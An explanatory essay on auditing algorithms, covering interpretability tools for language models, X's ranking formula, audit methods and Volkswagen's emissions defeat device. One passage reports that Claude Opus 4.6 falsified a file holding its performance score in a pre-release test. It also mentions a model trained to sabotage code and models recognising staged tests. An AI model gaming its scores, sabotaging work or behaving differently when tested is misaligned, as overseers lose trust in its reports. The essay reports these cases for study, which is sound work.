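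Asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for examining how it did so. When Claude adds two numbers, one group of features works out the last digit while another works out the rough size of the answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, cites an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added has little to do with how it got the result. Passig's bird program had the same fault because it chose its explanation after the fact.

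### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a faster way to examine a model's internal activity. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers calculate which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They average this over a thousand prompts so that the result doesn't depend on a single context. They can then list the words whose patterns best match the model's activity at any moment.

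Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared on the list partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

The lens could help auditors. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it falsified the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" appeared on the list as the model wrote the false numbers.

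But a list of words still needs interpreting. "Fake" appeared while a model was reading a test scenario that the researchers had made up, and Anthropic takes this to mean that the model had recognised the scenario as staged. The word also appeared in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, where Anthropic takes it as a sign of the model's own bad intentions. An auditor who saw only the word could not tell which meaning applied.

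The patterns also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could no longer do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. That last task is sorting texts into categories, which Grok also does when it labels posts for X. If Grok resembles Claude here, the lens would show little of how it chooses those labels.

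*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the announcement, describes other limits. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss an idea that takes a phrase to express. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly unreadable.

Dehaene and colleagues, among the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, called the work an important step towards making language models interpretable, but they doubted that each item on the lists should be treated as a separate idea. About 25 words may be active at once, and several may describe the same thing. Later analysis suggested that they represent around six separate ideas.

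### What open weights allow

Most of these findings concern Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it. But they can repeat them on open-weight models, which anyone may download. Neel Nanda, who leads research of this kind at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the July findings on such a model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a small example on another. Anthropic (2025) had already released its tracing tools for popular open-weight models, along with a website where people can make their own graphs.

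Someone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes, switch off a feature, or run the same input a thousand times with one word changed. Nobody else can alter her copy while she studies it, so she avoids the difficulty Seaver had with feeds that change from week to week. A user with just a chat window can only vary the input, and the company may replace the model overnight.

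But publishing the weights doesn't make them easier to read. Programmers usually put names and comments in source code to explain what each part is for, while a file of weights is a very long table of numbers such as 0.0173. Reading a billion weights at five seconds each would take nearly 700 years of working days, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because no single weight means much without the others. Publishers of open weights also often leave out the training data. Without it, a critic who suspects that a face detector was trained on too few dark faces can test the detector on dark faces, but she can't count how many were in the training data.

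### A new difficulty or a bigger one

Passig, who traced such complaints back to the 1960s, thinks the difficulty is old. She imagines a chess program that learns nothing and contains a tree of every possible move. The tree would cover about 10^120 games, and she thinks a simple learned program would be easier to understand. Lazar partly agrees. He writes that software was already too complex for any one person to understand fully, but that machine learning has added new sources of complexity and made the problem much worse.

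The argument that learned models are unknowable in a new way is that there are no reasons behind them to recover. When Weizenbaum complained that the history of large programs was lost, he assumed that somebody had once had a purpose for each patch, so good records would have solved much of his problem. With a learned model, a company could keep every training example and every adjustment in order, repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, and its engineers might still be unable to say why the model flags a particular message.

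Someone who thinks the difficulty is old can answer that biologists have learned a great deal about organisms that nobody designed. The Texas experiment shows that at least some parts of a learned model have a meaning that people can find and test. A learned model is also easier to experiment on than Facebook's 55 subsystems, because it is a single object that a researcher can copy and rerun under identical conditions.

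Both answers are partly right. Learned models are new in having no author whose reasons could explain them, so large ones have to be studied by experiment, much as biologists study cells. How much people can learn that way is a matter of degree, and it has already changed since Burrell wrote. Neither answer applies to every system that learns, as the three rules from Florida show. An operator who says that nobody can understand its model because it learned from data should therefore also have to show that a readable model would do worse.

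## Whether an algorithm can be judged apart from its use

Someone can read an algorithm, understand every step and still not know whether anything is wrong with it. A judge might use the three-rule list from Florida to keep people in jail, while a charity might use it to choose whom to offer job training. The rules would be the same, but most people would object more to the judge's use of them.

Sandvig and colleagues think a critic can still reach some moral conclusions by reading the algorithm. In an article that began as a response to Daniel Neyland, they imagine a system of the kind he studied, in which software analyzes camera footage from airports and train stations and alerts an operator when something may need attention. They suppose that the designers want to avoid racism and that the operator has learned to disregard race. If the system still singles people out by race, the fault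 is probably in the software.

### A published filter for skin

In one version of this system, the software picks people out by the colour of their skin. Sandvig and colleagues take the method from *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996), which describes a program that searches collections of images for nudes. The program looks for areas of skin, then tries to assemble them into limbs and bodies. The paper says only that the hue and saturation of skin must be "appropriate". The numbers are in Fleck and Forsyth's *Naked People Skin Filter*, a web page that invites readers to use the filter in other applications. A pixel counts as skin if the area around it has little texture and its colour falls in either of these ranges:

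- hue between 110 and 150, with saturation between 20 and 60
- hue between 130 and 170, with saturation between 30 and 130

The filter defines hue and saturation differently from ordinary photo software. An image file stores each pixel as three brightness values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The filter adds 1 to each value, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by 105. (It also adds a little random noise, which the example below leaves out.) It then calculates Rg, the red result minus the green one, and By, the blue result minus the average of the other two. By is therefore negative for yellowish colours.

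On a graph with By running across and Rg running up, greys are at the centre, where both differences are zero. A pixel's hue is its direction from the centre in degrees, and its saturation is its distance from the centre. Rg is 20 when red is about 1.55 times as bright as green. Because the filter uses logarithms, doubling the light on a face barely changes either difference.

The two pixels below have the usual values for the "dark skin" and "light skin" squares on a ColorChecker, a card that photographers use to test colours.

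| | Dark square | Light square |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 115, 82, 68 | 194, 150, 130 |
| Rg | 15.3 | 11.7 |
| By | −16.1 | −12.3 |
| Hue | 136 | 137 |
| Saturation | 22 | 17 |
| Within the ranges? | yes | no |

The light pixel fails because its saturation is below 20. Fleck and Forsyth explain that melanin makes skin colour more saturated, so pale skin is closest to the lower limit. Sandvig and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they wrote that such an algorithm might reliably find only dark-skinned people.

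But the light pixel can still pass. The program first finds the darkest value in the picture and subtracts it from every pixel. If that value is 30, the light pixel's saturation rises to 21 and it passes. Even if the pixel fails, the program marks it as skin when at least an eighth of the pixels around it have passed. A critic who knows only the two ranges would therefore get some pixels wrong.

The filter would also be poor at sorting people by race. The two pixels have almost the same hue, and the filter ignores brightness, so it cannot tell yellow from brown. Its designers wanted it to find everybody's skin. Most people in their test pictures were white, so they used additional images to tune it for other races. It also accepted some wood, bread and off-white walls. An airport that wanted to select travellers by race would have to change the ranges.

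A reader of an algorithm can also see intentions that nobody had. Fleck and Forsyth call the filter's two overlapping ranges "a historical accident" and advise anyone who rewrites the filter to use a single region, but a reader might take the ranges for separate definitions of light and dark skin.

### Three ways for race to enter

Sandvig and colleagues first ask what would happen if the surveillance software selected people by a fixed range of skin colours. The effect would depend on where and why somebody used it. Police looking for a particular person may have good reason to include skin colour in the description. The same program might also treat people differently in Finland and in Singapore because the natural light differs. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that, if only consequences count, this algorithm can't be racist by itself, though it can help make a system racist.

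People who hold that nobody should take race into account for any purpose can condemn the algorithm as soon as they read the range of colours. Sandvig and colleagues don't hold this view. One problem with it is that it would also forbid what Fleck and Forsyth did, since they had to consider race when they tuned their skin filter to recognise more than white skin.

In another version, the software learns what to flag from past decisions. Suppose that among travellers who left a bag unattended, guards reported 30 of every 100 with dark skin but only 10 of every 100 with light skin. A model trained to predict those reports may learn to flag dark-skinned people, even though it has no category for race. The operator would see mostly dark-skinned travellers without knowing why. A critic could read the whole training procedure and find no fault in it, because the same procedure could learn to tell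 ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. To find the bias, she would have to examine the guards' reports or test the finished model. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys such software may have a duty to check the training data, even if its designer could not have foreseen the problem.

In the last version, the software records race but doesn't use it to decide whom to flag. Another program might use the record later, or the operator might be able to sort the pictures by it. Sandvig and colleagues see less potential for racism here, especially if the operator has to choose that way of sorting. Grok's unused political labels in X's 2025 code were similar. A critic can learn from the code that the information exists but not how someone will use it later, though she might reasonably object to collecting it at all.

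### Character, consequences and rules

The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, requires its members to be honest, to avoid harm and to respect copyright. Sandvig and colleagues point out that each requirement rests on a different kind of moral reasoning. Honesty is a matter of character, avoiding harm is about consequences, and respecting copyright means following a rule. They ask which kind of reasoning would work for algorithms.

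Computer scientists describe some algorithms in terms of character. A "fair" algorithm gives each stream of data its turn, a "greedy" one takes whatever looks best at each step, and a "vindictive" one penalises computers that have used more than their share of a network. But these words aren't moral judgements. The standard method for finding the cheapest way to connect towns by cable is greedy, and calling it that isn't a criticism. Sandvig and colleagues reject judging algorithms by their character because character involves intentions, which they don't think an algorithm has. A virtuous person also adapts to circumstances, whereas an algorithm applies its rule rigidly.

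They find consequences the most useful basis for judgement. This requires a critic to know, or at least imagine, how people will use the algorithm. She can still say something general if the consequences are much the same in most places. Boston's old school rule, for example, punishes some honest families wherever a popular school has too few seats. But the rule would hurt nobody in a town where every school had seats to spare. So even this judgement, one of the best examples of what reading an algorithm can achieve, assumes that the town has a school with too few seats.

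Rules would let a critic judge an algorithm without any such assumption. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of a program that sends spam with a forged sender address. This violates the protocol that governs email, so one could call the algorithm unethical even if no spam ever arrived. They leave open whether more rules of this kind exist. Their claim that an algorithm can be wrong in itself therefore depends on the kind of reasoning they are least sure about. The email example is also doubtful. A company's security staff may forge an address to test whether employees fall for it, and few people would call that wrong. If the rule makes an exception for them, the critic again has to know who is using the program and why.

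### The system and the people

Neyland thinks critics should always study algorithms in their setting, because an algorithm has no fixed character or power of its own. Sandvig and colleagues reply that this amounts to judging algorithms by their consequences, and that a critic can consider the setting and still read the algorithm closely.

An example from the philosopher Catherine Stinson supports Neyland. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson also once supervised an exam for students at the end of the alphabet, nearly all of them Asian. The sorting did these students no harm, because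 their room had the same desks, paper and lighting as the others.

Stinson nevertheless concludes that algorithms themselves can be biased, partly because she defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task. By her definition, using alphabetical order to allocate scarce teachers and using it to seat people at an exam are different algorithms. By Knuth's definition they are the same algorithm, and Neyland is right that a critic can't judge it without knowing the task.

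Kroll, who holds people responsible for what their systems do, would ask who chose alphabetical order and who failed to hire the teachers. Sandvig and colleagues thought it fruitless to look for someone to blame for HP's webcam. Stinson separates the question of where in a system a bias arises from the question of who is responsible for it, since either can be answered without the other.

Both answers are useful, though to different people. A parent in Toronto whose child missed two weeks of school needs a person to explain the absence and make up for it. A school board elsewhere about to sort its own pupils needs to know what can go wrong with alphabetical order. Published methods in particular can outlast the people who first used them. Fleck and Forsyth can hardly answer for everyone who adapts their filter, but they did warn those people about its weaknesses.

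### Value judgements inside a method

Some algorithms require their designers to make a moral choice before anyone uses them. In *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011) discuss software that examines medical images for diseased cells. The software needs a threshold for how abnormal a cell must look to count as diseased. A low threshold causes more false alarms (false positives), and a high one misses more disease (false negatives). Kraemer and colleagues argue that two designers with different values can therefore have good reason to write different algorithms.

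Suppose 50 of 1,000 cells are diseased. With a low threshold, the software misses 2 of them and wrongly flags 190 healthy cells. With a high threshold, it misses 15 and wrongly flags 19. The low threshold avoids 13 misses but adds 171 false alarms. A designer who thinks a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the low threshold, and one who thinks it is less bad than that should choose the high one, even if the two agree on every fact about the cells.

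A programmer can't avoid this choice by picking a number without thinking, because any threshold favours one kind of mistake over the other. She could show doctors the abnormality score and let them set the threshold, but then the doctors would have to make the choice. Kraemer and colleagues make this argument only for some algorithms, and it doesn't apply to insertion sort, which has no threshold.

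The nude finder involved the same choice. It found 72 of the 138 nudes in the test and wrongly flagged 48 of 1,401 other images. In a later article, Forsyth and Fleck write that finding half of the offensive images is enough for a manager who wants to know whether someone keeps downloading them, and that false alarms are usually the greater problem because they annoy the user. A parent or an airport might weigh misses and false alarms differently.

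Value judgements can also be hidden in what an algorithm is designed to minimise. Stinson discusses k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups. It chooses a centre for each group to make the sum of the squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre as small as possible. If a council used k-means to place two clinics on a road with 50 households at kilometre 0, 50 at kilometre 10 and 5 at kilometre 20, one clinic would go at kilometre 0 and the other near kilometre 11. The five remote households would have to travel about 9 kilometres, and everyone else less than one.

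Researchers have designed a fairer version of k-means that, in a case Stinson describes, gives a small, distant group its own centre. If the council gave the five households their own clinic, the other 100 would each have to travel 5 kilometres. Some people would call that fair and others wasteful. Anyone who reads how standard k-means works can see that it favours large groups over small, distant ones, but to object they also have to know that the council is using it to place clinics. Nobody would care if the council were using it to reduce the number of colours in a picture.

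### What X's formula rewards

X's formula for ranking posts also contains value judgements, and anyone can read it. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) argue that the formula's form helps unreliable sources and that X can't fix this by changing the weights.

Li and Gao use the 2023 weights (13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like) for X's weighted sum of predicted reactions, and add a weight of 2 for a quote, which is a repost with a comment. They call replies and quotes thoughtful because people have to write something, and likes and reposts instant because each takes one click.

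Suppose one post explains how officials count postal votes, and another is an angry picture about a stolen election. The explanation has a 10% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like, so it scores 1.35 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.55. The picture's chances are 5%, 60% and 80%, so it scores 0.675 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.675. The picture ranks first, although it is half as likely to get a reply.

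If X doubled the weight of a reply to 27, the explanation would lead by 2.9 to 2.35, but a similar picture with an 8% chance of a reply would beat it with 3.16. As long as likes add to a post's score, they can make up for some missing replies, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". The weights determine how many likes it takes. In 2023, a post needed 27 extra percentage points in its chance of a like to make up for one point less in its chance of a reply, and in August 2026 it needed ten. Li and Gao prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates between reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so a study that tries enough different weights covers all such formulas.

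They propose multiplying the score by what they call a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the weighted chances of replies and quotes. In their main version, the gate rises smoothly with the sum of these and is 0.5 when the sum is 1. The explanation has 1.35 from replies, so its gate is 0.67 and its final score is 1.04. The first picture has 0.675, so its gate is 0.34 and its final score is 0.57. Even if every viewer were certain to like and repost that picture, it would score only 0.75.

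### What the simulation adds

Anyone can check the argument so far by hand, but it doesn't show that unreliable sources post more pictures of this kind, or that the gate would hold them back. Li and Gao could not experiment on X, so they built a simulation from about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled posts according to the websites linked in them, using a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts got a label.

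Li and Gao then trained a small ranking model to predict reactions from 18 facts about a post's author, its text and its time of posting. X's model used several thousand such facts in 2023. None of the 18 describes the viewer, so their model makes one estimate per post, whereas X's makes a separate one for each viewer. They took 2,500 posts from each kind of source and gave each post views in proportion to its score, about 101 for a typical post. They generated reactions at random from the model's estimates and ran each scoring rule 100 times.

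In Li and Gao's data, posts from unreliable sources got only about a third as many views on X as posts from mainstream outlets, and their simulation reproduced this fairly well. The paper's title, however, suggests that unreliable sources spread faster. The advantage Li and Gao want to remove is the extra views these sources get compared with what they would get if X required thoughtful reactions. When they write that a rule "narrows the gap", they mean that it pushes unreliable sources further behind mainstream outlets.

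The gate pushed posts from unreliable sources about 38 views further behind on average, compared with 16 and 3 views for two other designs. Li and Gao tried changing only the weights, but about three quarters of the 2,083 sets they tested helped the unreliable sources. The most effective set achieved 75% of the gate's effect, but it gave weight only to quotes. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no detectable difference.

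Li and Gao repeated the analysis in 46 variations, which included retraining the model, giving it more data, replacing it with other types of model, using posts from another week and changing which reactions counted as thoughtful. Every variation gave a result in the same direction. But all of them used posts from the same collection and the same labels for sources, so they can't reveal a problem with either. Three of the variations changed the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000 and gave identical results, because the simulation calculates each post's views and reactions without using the pool of users.

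Two of Li and Gao's results also cast doubt on their explanation. If the problem is that likes stand in for replies, X should be able to fix most of it by ignoring likes and reposts. In the simulation, ignoring them achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. Li and Gao also tried a gate that required likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. They report that its effect was 12 views smaller than the original gate's, or about two thirds as large. They stress that the two gates demote different posts, which does show that the choice of reactions matters. But much of the measured effect seems to come from having any gate at all. A gate lowers most scores, and the simulation then gives far more views to the posts that pass.

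Li and Gao therefore also measured the gate's effect with the total number of views held fixed. The share of views going to unreliable sources fell by 5%, so a share of 20% would become 19%. A stricter gate reduced it by about 8%. Li and Gao found no loss of engagement, but that estimate comes from the same small model, and real users might react differently to a different feed.

Their conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. The published formula shows that likes can make up for replies, but the claim that unreliable sources benefit from this rests partly on data from real posts. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies accounted for 33% of combined replies, reposts and quotes on posts from unreliable sources, compared with 46% on posts from mainstream ones. The size of the gate's effect and any claim about how posts spread depend on the simulation. Simulated users don't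 pass posts on to their followers, so the simulation can't show a rumour travelling from person to person.

Any claim about how the gate treats misinformation depends on how posts are labelled. A site's reliability does not establish whether a particular story is true. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They got a similar result with 851 posts that carried fact-checking notes from X's users. They accept that the gate does not detect misinformation.

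### What X's feed shows real users

Evidence from X's real users suggests that a reply is often a sign of annoyance, which conflicts with another of Li and Gao's assumptions, that a reply is a sign of thought. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from 715 Americans who, in September and October 2024, installed a browser extension that collected the posts in their feeds. The participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model rated which values each post expressed, and the researchers checked which posts from followed accounts X was more likely to show in the For You feed.

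People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a participant's values and those in posts from accounts she followed was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the correlation between her values and those X promoted was −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

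Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Only 6.8% of the reactions were replies, but the 2023 code gave them far more weight than likes. Suppose a woman who cares about nature argues with a post that mocks conservationists. X counts her reply as a strong sign of interest and shows her more such posts, and she replies to those too.

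The published code was therefore useful even to researchers who studied only the feed, because it gave them a possible cause for what they saw. But they did not test that cause by experiment, and they had little data on it. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 participants to posts with value ratings, and if 6.8% of those reactions were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein told a reporter that he didn't know why the effect was stronger for Democrats. Democrats might argue more with posts they dislike, or X might have more right-wing posts to show them, according to Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

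In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. Users only slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose for them over the newest posts from accounts they followed. They were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Whether the algorithm served its users well depends on whether we judge by what they did or by what they said they wanted. X could also have used a different kind of formula. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets users choose which values to promote, and the resulting feeds differed greatly from feeds ranked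 by engagement.

These findings make it hard to say whether X should reward replies. Li and Gao's gate would promote posts likely to get replies, including, perhaps, posts that provoke arguments. Epstein's theory suggests that X should give replies less weight. X had reduced their weight by August 2026. A critic can't tell from the code whether that was an improvement, because the answer depends on why people reply. Both studies used data from 2024, before the change.

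IT之家 reports that after Epstein's study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had adjusted its algorithm and now recommended only about a tenth as much content designed to make people angry. Outsiders could test that claim without the code by collecting people's feeds again.

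## What auditors can establish with each kind of access

Copies of people's feeds could show whether X now recommends less content designed to make people angry, as its former head of product said. An auditor would need X's settings to find out whether X made this change by cutting the weight it gives replies. She would need internal emails, or staff who have to answer her questions, to find out whether a study of the feed prompted the change. Anyone who says that X's feed can or can't be understood should say which of these questions they want answered.

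### Five ways to audit a platform

In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system for booking flights, and travel agents across the United States later used it to book most airlines. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the list, so a team at American worked on what its staff called "screen science", picking ranking criteria that favored American's own flights. Agents and rival airlines noticed from the screen alone that the first flight was often an American one that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

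*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) uses this story to introduce five ways of examining an online platform. It bases them on the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical audit study, researchers send employers equivalent CVs, some under the name "Emily" and some under the name "Lakisha", and compare how many replies each name gets.

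They had little faith in the code audit. They expected companies to keep their algorithms secret, and feared that publication would help spammers. They also thought that nobody could interpret a big platform's algorithm just by reading it, since it would never contain a line that explicitly discriminates against people who aren't white. (*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) adds that discrimination may emerge from training, in which case a review of the code won't find it.) Their example was Reddit, which at the time published all its code except the part that protected voting from spambots. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what the published ranking formula did, and some ran it on data to find out.

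Two years later, the same four scholars urged critics to read algorithms closely. The two articles are compatible because the later one is about short published methods and the earlier one is about catching a large platform misbehaving.

The other four designs that Sandvig and colleagues describe don't require access to the code. An auditor can ask users what they saw, or collect it with their permission, as Epstein and colleagues did with a browser extension. This doesn't interfere with the platform, but if poorer users get worse search results, she can't tell whether the platform treated them differently or they searched for different things. She can write a program that requests many pages, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* did to count Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres of film. She can create fake users, or sock puppets, that differ in only one respect, which is a good way to find a cause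 but gives the platform false data. Or she can pay real people to do the searches, the design that Sandvig and colleagues found most promising. Hannak's measurement of Google's personalisation used both paid people and fake accounts.

In 2014 Sandvig and his colleagues worried that the US law against computer hacking made scraping and sock puppets crimes. They found it absurd that an auditor might go to prison for using a program to pose as a user but could legally hire a person to do the same tests. Sandvig later sued the US government over the law, and in 2020 a federal judge held that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under it. Platforms can still close an auditor's accounts.

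### Almost nobody reads the code

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. In 87 of them, researchers scraped results without posing as any particular kind of user, and in 48 they imitated users with particular characteristics. Thirty-two relied on real users, ten repurposed a platform's own advertising tools, and platforms ran three themselves. Only one was a code audit, and it examined news apps whose code was already public. Urman and colleagues attribute the rarity of code audits to the secrecy of most platforms' code.

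An earlier review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), found four code audits among 62 studies. Urman and colleagues counted fewer partly because they left out systems the public can't use directly, such as police face recognition.

Many of the gaps in what researchers have learned from outputs exist because nobody has tried to fill them, not because of secrecy. Anyone with an internet connection can search Google in Hindi, which about 600 million people speak, but none of the 176 studies examined content in Hindi. Three quarters of the studies looked at English, and more than half included data from the United States. Sixty-seven examined Google Search, and five examined TikTok.

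### Why outputs are not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than an AI system's outputs. Developers had mostly given outside auditors black-box access, which let them only enter inputs and read the results. With white-box access, an auditor can also read the model's weights, watch its internal activity and train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

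An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but can't prove that there are no faults. A system that fails on average once in every 333 uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. With a million uses a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day. Random tests are also likely to miss failures that only a rare input sets off.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could pose as a conservative and as a liberal, ask each time about a hundred policies, and find no difference. But the chatbot might still pander on the hundred-and-first. With white-box access, she could check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between the two users. If no test can tell from the activity which user is which, the model has nothing to base its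 flattery on. (She would have to trust that her test was good enough to find the difference, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.)

Further training can also reveal abilities that questions alone may miss. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but training it on a few new examples can bring them back. An auditor who can't train the model won't know whether an ability is gone or only dormant.

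*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, because it provides evidence about the specific system being audited. Documents describe what the developer meant to build, and a set of weights may belong to a different version from the one in use. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to keep testing outputs but to have other access as well. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over its AI law and claimed there would "always be better methods" than source code for verifying how well an AI system performs. That may be true of performance, but auditors may also need to find the cause of a failure, which is a different problem.

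| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system treated the cases she tried or the people she sampled | Why, and what happens in other cases |
| Source code | Which rules exist, and whether they match the law or the operator's promises | How strongly the rules act if settings or models are missing, and whether this is the code in use |
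| Settings and logs | Which rules were on, and what happened to a particular person | Whether the rules are justified |
| Model weights | How the model responds to any input she chooses, and some of what happens inside it | Where it learned a bias |
| Training data | Who or what is missing from the examples | What the model learned from them |
| Documents and staff | What the makers wanted, and what they knew and when | Whether their account is true |

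### How Volkswagen's software came to light

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Regulators test new models on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule takes 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. The test is a careful output audit, and Volkswagen's cars passed it for years.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with measuring equipment and drove them around California. On five routes, one car exceeded the American emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. On the rollers at the state regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, under the limit of about 0.043. The worse car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70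 times as much on the road as on the rollers. The report doesn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

These numbers didn't prove that anyone had cheated. An engineer could have blamed the terrain, since on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the limit but kept within it on flat stretches with cruise control on. The third car counted against that explanation because it met the limit on every route except the mountain one. Thompson and colleagues didn't speculate about cheating, and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

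The regulators could make Volkswagen explain itself, which the researchers couldn't do. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during tests. This was 16 months after the road measurements came out. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars sold in the United States at about 590,000 and their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

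### What the firmware revealed

Hardly anything was public about how the software worked until Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analyzed it in *How They Did It*. They had no source code, so they worked from firmware, the machine instructions that run on a car's engine computer. They downloaded much of it from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also used technical engine-tuning documents that car enthusiasts trade online.

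The crucial part of the program determines whether the car is undergoing a test, but its German name means "customer-specific acoustic condition", which would lead a reader to think it concerned engine noise. If the engine starts within certain ranges of temperature and air pressure, which are usual both in laboratories and on the road, the software defaults to test mode and runs the engine cleanly. It then checks for conditions that would switch this mode off.

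The software detects an emissions test by comparing the distance driven with the time elapsed. Later versions store up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance that a car on a known test could have covered at each moment. If one pair allows 4 to 8 kilometres after ten minutes and another allows 1 to 5, a car that has driven 12 kilometres by then is outside both ranges, and the software rules out both tests for the rest of the trip. Once the car has been outside every pair at least once, the software switches to its road settings. A car on the rollers stays within the pair for its test, so it runs clean to the end. The software doesn't have to be very accurate, because if it mistakes an ordinary drive for a test, the car just pollutes less than usual for a while.

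Contag and colleagues wrote a program to look for such curves in other firmware. It examined 926 files and found a potential defeat device (the legal term for such software) in 406. In at least 268 of these, the result of the check could alter how much exhaust gas the engine recirculates to reduce nitrogen oxides, and the researchers confirmed that it did in 247. Documents from 2005 and 2006 show no curves, those from May 2007 show five pairs, and those from 2009 show seven. Four files for the Passat apparently date from December 2014, after California had begun to investigate. They also check the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn when the car is on rollers.

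This code audit succeeded where audits of X's code failed, even though firmware is far harder to read than source code. One reason is that the firmware contained the settings. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch, which made the engine computer, wrote it, and each carmaker filled in the numbers for its own models. In six files for the Amarok, a pickup truck, the curves were present but deactivated. Someone with Bosch's code but not the numbers could have seen that it could recognise a test, but not which test or whether the feature was on. Readers of X's 2025 code were in the same position, because all its ranking weights were set to zero.

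The search program could find only defeat devices that use curves, so it would have missed a timer that Contag and colleagues found by reading documents and firmware for the Fiat 500X. The timer makes the car clean one of its catalysts less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts. The European test at the time lasted just under 20 minutes. They consider the timer a defeat device too, although Fiat Chrysler had stated in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a test.

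Firmware also doesn't show who ordered the device or how much the cars polluted. Investigators needed people at the company to tell them who ordered it, and they had to measure the pollution on a drive through California.

Carmakers had taken advantage of published tests before. In the early 1990s, some of General Motors' Cadillacs burned a dirtier mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, and regulators always tested with it off. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the firmware, said in a UC San Diego news release that testing on rollers is "just not enough anymore". Casper and colleagues similarly warn that an AI developer who knows an auditor's questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

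### Proving which program ran

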